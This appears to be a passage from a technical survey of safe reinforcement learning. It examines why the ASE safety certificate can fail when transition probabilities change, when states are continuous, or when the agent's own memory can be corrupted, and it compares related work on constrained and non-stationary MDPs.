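ASE can rely on its old confidence intervals forever only if the transition probabilities never change. But not every change is dangerous, because whether a certified set is closed depends only on which outcomes are possible.

| Change after certification | Effect on the certified set |
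|---|---|
| A possible outcome becomes more or less likely | Still closed, so the agent stays safe |
| A possible outcome becomes impossible | Still closed, but the agent may lose its way back |
| A new outcome becomes possible | May no longer be closed |

Suppose the third kind of change happens on the two ropes. After the agent has certified the crossing, a wind starts that can blow it off either rope. Falls on the low rope would reveal the danger, but ASE ignores all results for a pair after m tries. Even before that limit, recording a fall would not help, because ASE never removes a pair from the certified set.

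A gradual change also violates the assumption about τ, because an outcome that starts out impossible and slowly becomes likely must pass through every probability between 0 and τ. Suppose the chance of falling during a walk rises steadily from 0 to 0.3 over a million steps, on both ropes. An agent that spent its first 1,847 steps practising one walk on the low rope would have a 60% chance of never falling in that time. If it didn't fall, it could certify the same walk on the high rope, where each attempt would carry a 3% risk of death by step 100,000.

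CoLSAFE-MDP has a similar weakness. Murali and colleagues intersect each new interval for a state's safety value with all the earlier ones, so that the certified set never shrinks. The lower end of the interval can therefore never fall, even if the state becomes less safe. After a large enough change, the new interval would no longer overlap the earlier ones, which would show that some premise is false, but the published algorithm does not check for this.

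Agents usually handle a changing world by discarding old data. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) describes a dominant line of work that assumes a limit on either the total change in the world, called a variation budget, or the number of changes. Its agents restart their estimates from time to time or use only recent observations.

A variation budget cannot restore ASE's guarantee. Even if an action's outcome probabilities may change by only 0.001 in total, the probability of a fatal outcome can rise from 0 to 0.0005. An agent that then took the action 1,000 times would have a 39% chance of dying. Ruling this out requires a guarantee that no new outcome ever appears, however much the probabilities of the existing ones change.

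Theorems about changing worlds therefore usually limit cost or lost reward instead. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) divides learning into blocks of episodes and restarts its estimates in each. In one of its two settings, the agent must know how much the transitions and the safety function can change within each block.

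*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) includes an algorithm that does not need to know the variation budget. Its bound on the total violation over K episodes grows with K^(7/8), so the bound on the average violation per episode halves only when the number of episodes increases 256-fold. With a slower algorithm, a 16-fold increase is enough. The total violation can be reduced to zero only if the number of episodes is large enough.

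When total violation is the sum of how far each episode falls above or below the limit, cautious episodes may cancel out dangerous ones. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) counts only the excesses. If a learner alternates between exceeding its limit by 1 and staying 1 below it over K episodes, its total violation is 0 by the first method and K/2 by the second.

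Other theorems allow some parts of the problem to change arbitrarily while others stay fixed. In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025), an adversary may choose new rewards and costs for every episode, but the transition probabilities stay the same. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) keeps every episode within the limit while an adversary chooses the losses, but the costs that define safety are random, not adversarial.

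*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) allows the dynamics to change. The agent fits its model only to recent episodes, and the proof accounts for how much the dynamics may have changed since then. The theorem bounds the loss in performance but does not guarantee safety.

A certificate that expires comes closer to what ASE would need. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) presents TVSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt that also models how safety values change over time. In the paper's tests, TVSafeOpt certified only safe settings, while SafeOpt, which ignores time, certified some unsafe ones. TVSafeOpt guarantees near-optimal performance only during periods when the problem stops changing.

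If safety values could fall by at most 0.01 per hour, the rover's certificate for the cell on the 5° slope would expire after 36 hours, because the lower end of the interval was −0.19 and the threshold was −0.55. The rover would have to measure the cell again before then, or leave. This requires a known limit on how fast safety values can change, which an engineer could get wrong just like the Lipschitz constant.

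When conditions change, an agent can also become unsafe simply by learning too slowly. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats future states as unsafe if the agent could not adapt to them in time. In a simulated driving task, this reduced violations mainly in the period shortly after conditions changed. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the agent's safety constraints based on forecasts of how conditions will change.

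Forgetting is also a problem because old conditions may return. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested existing methods in three changing environments and found that they generally could not both satisfy the safety constraints and retain what they had learned.

### Too many states to list

ASE's proof relies on there being finitely many state-action pairs. The union bound adds up one set of error probabilities per pair, and the exploration algorithm stops because it can mark each pair only once. Lemma 5, which shows that a positive chance of getting home implies certainty of getting home, also needs finitely many states, because with infinitely many the chance could be arbitrarily close to zero.

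A robot whose position and speed vary continuously may never be in exactly the same state twice. Its count for each pair would then never exceed one, so it would never certify anything new, which is a safe failure and one that an outside observer could easily notice.

An engineer could divide the world into small cells and treat each cell as a state, but the number of tries ASE needs per state-action pair grows in proportion to the number of states. With a million cells and τ = 0.3, ASE needs about 62 million tries per pair. The cells also bring back the problem of situations that look the same. A step may be safe from one side of a cell and fatal from the other, and the agent would pool the results without noticing the error.

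Roderick and colleagues leave continuous worlds to future work and suggest combining their approach with kernel-based models, which use smoothness. As and colleagues' proof for ActSafe shows how smoothness can replace a list of states. Let J(π) be the true expected cost of a policy π, and let π′ be a policy already known to be safe. If π passes ActSafe's test, then

d ≥ P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≥ J(π′) + D(π, π′) ≥ J(π).

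The first inequality is the test. The others hold because P is at least the true cost of π′ and D bounds the difference in cost between the two policies. The proof works without counting states, but the agent must know how smooth the world is.

The safety of Prajapat and colleagues' method for drones and racing cars depends on the true dynamics being among its candidate models. This method does not count states either.

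### An agent that is part of its world

In a Markov decision process, the world affects the agent only through states and rewards. The agent's memory and program are not part of the world, so no event in the world can damage them. But a real robot's computer is a physical object that a fall, a power surge or an intruder can alter.

ASE's safety proof depends on this separation at every step. The induction assumes that the agent takes the action its algorithm selects, and that the certified set in its memory is the one it computed. If a fault added an uncertified pair to that set, the agent would treat the pair as safe. It could not detect the error by checking its records, because the records would be wrong.

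For delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy addresses this problem by making the boundary between agent and environment part of the agent's definition, so an event that breaks the boundary counts as destroying the agent. Destruction is irreversible from the agent's point of view, which makes it a trap like any other. States that corrupt the reward signal or the advisor can be handled similarly. Kosoy replaces each such state, in every hypothesis that contains it, with an inescapable state that gives zero reward, then runs the usual algorithm.

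This answer is consistent, but it requires the advisor to avoid every action that could corrupt the agent, including actions whose effects are hard to foresee. Kosoy also accepts that treating corruption as all or nothing is a great simplification, since a real advisor would avoid most of it but not all.

An engineer could apply the same idea to ASE by adding a state called "memory altered", giving every action there a negative reward, and letting the agent learn which actions might lead to it. But the engineer would have to know in advance what can alter the robot's memory, and the agent would need a reliable way to detect that this had happened on the practice rope. Also, if every action has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of corrupting the memory, no closed set of state-action pairs avoids that outcome, so the agent has no safe set to start from.
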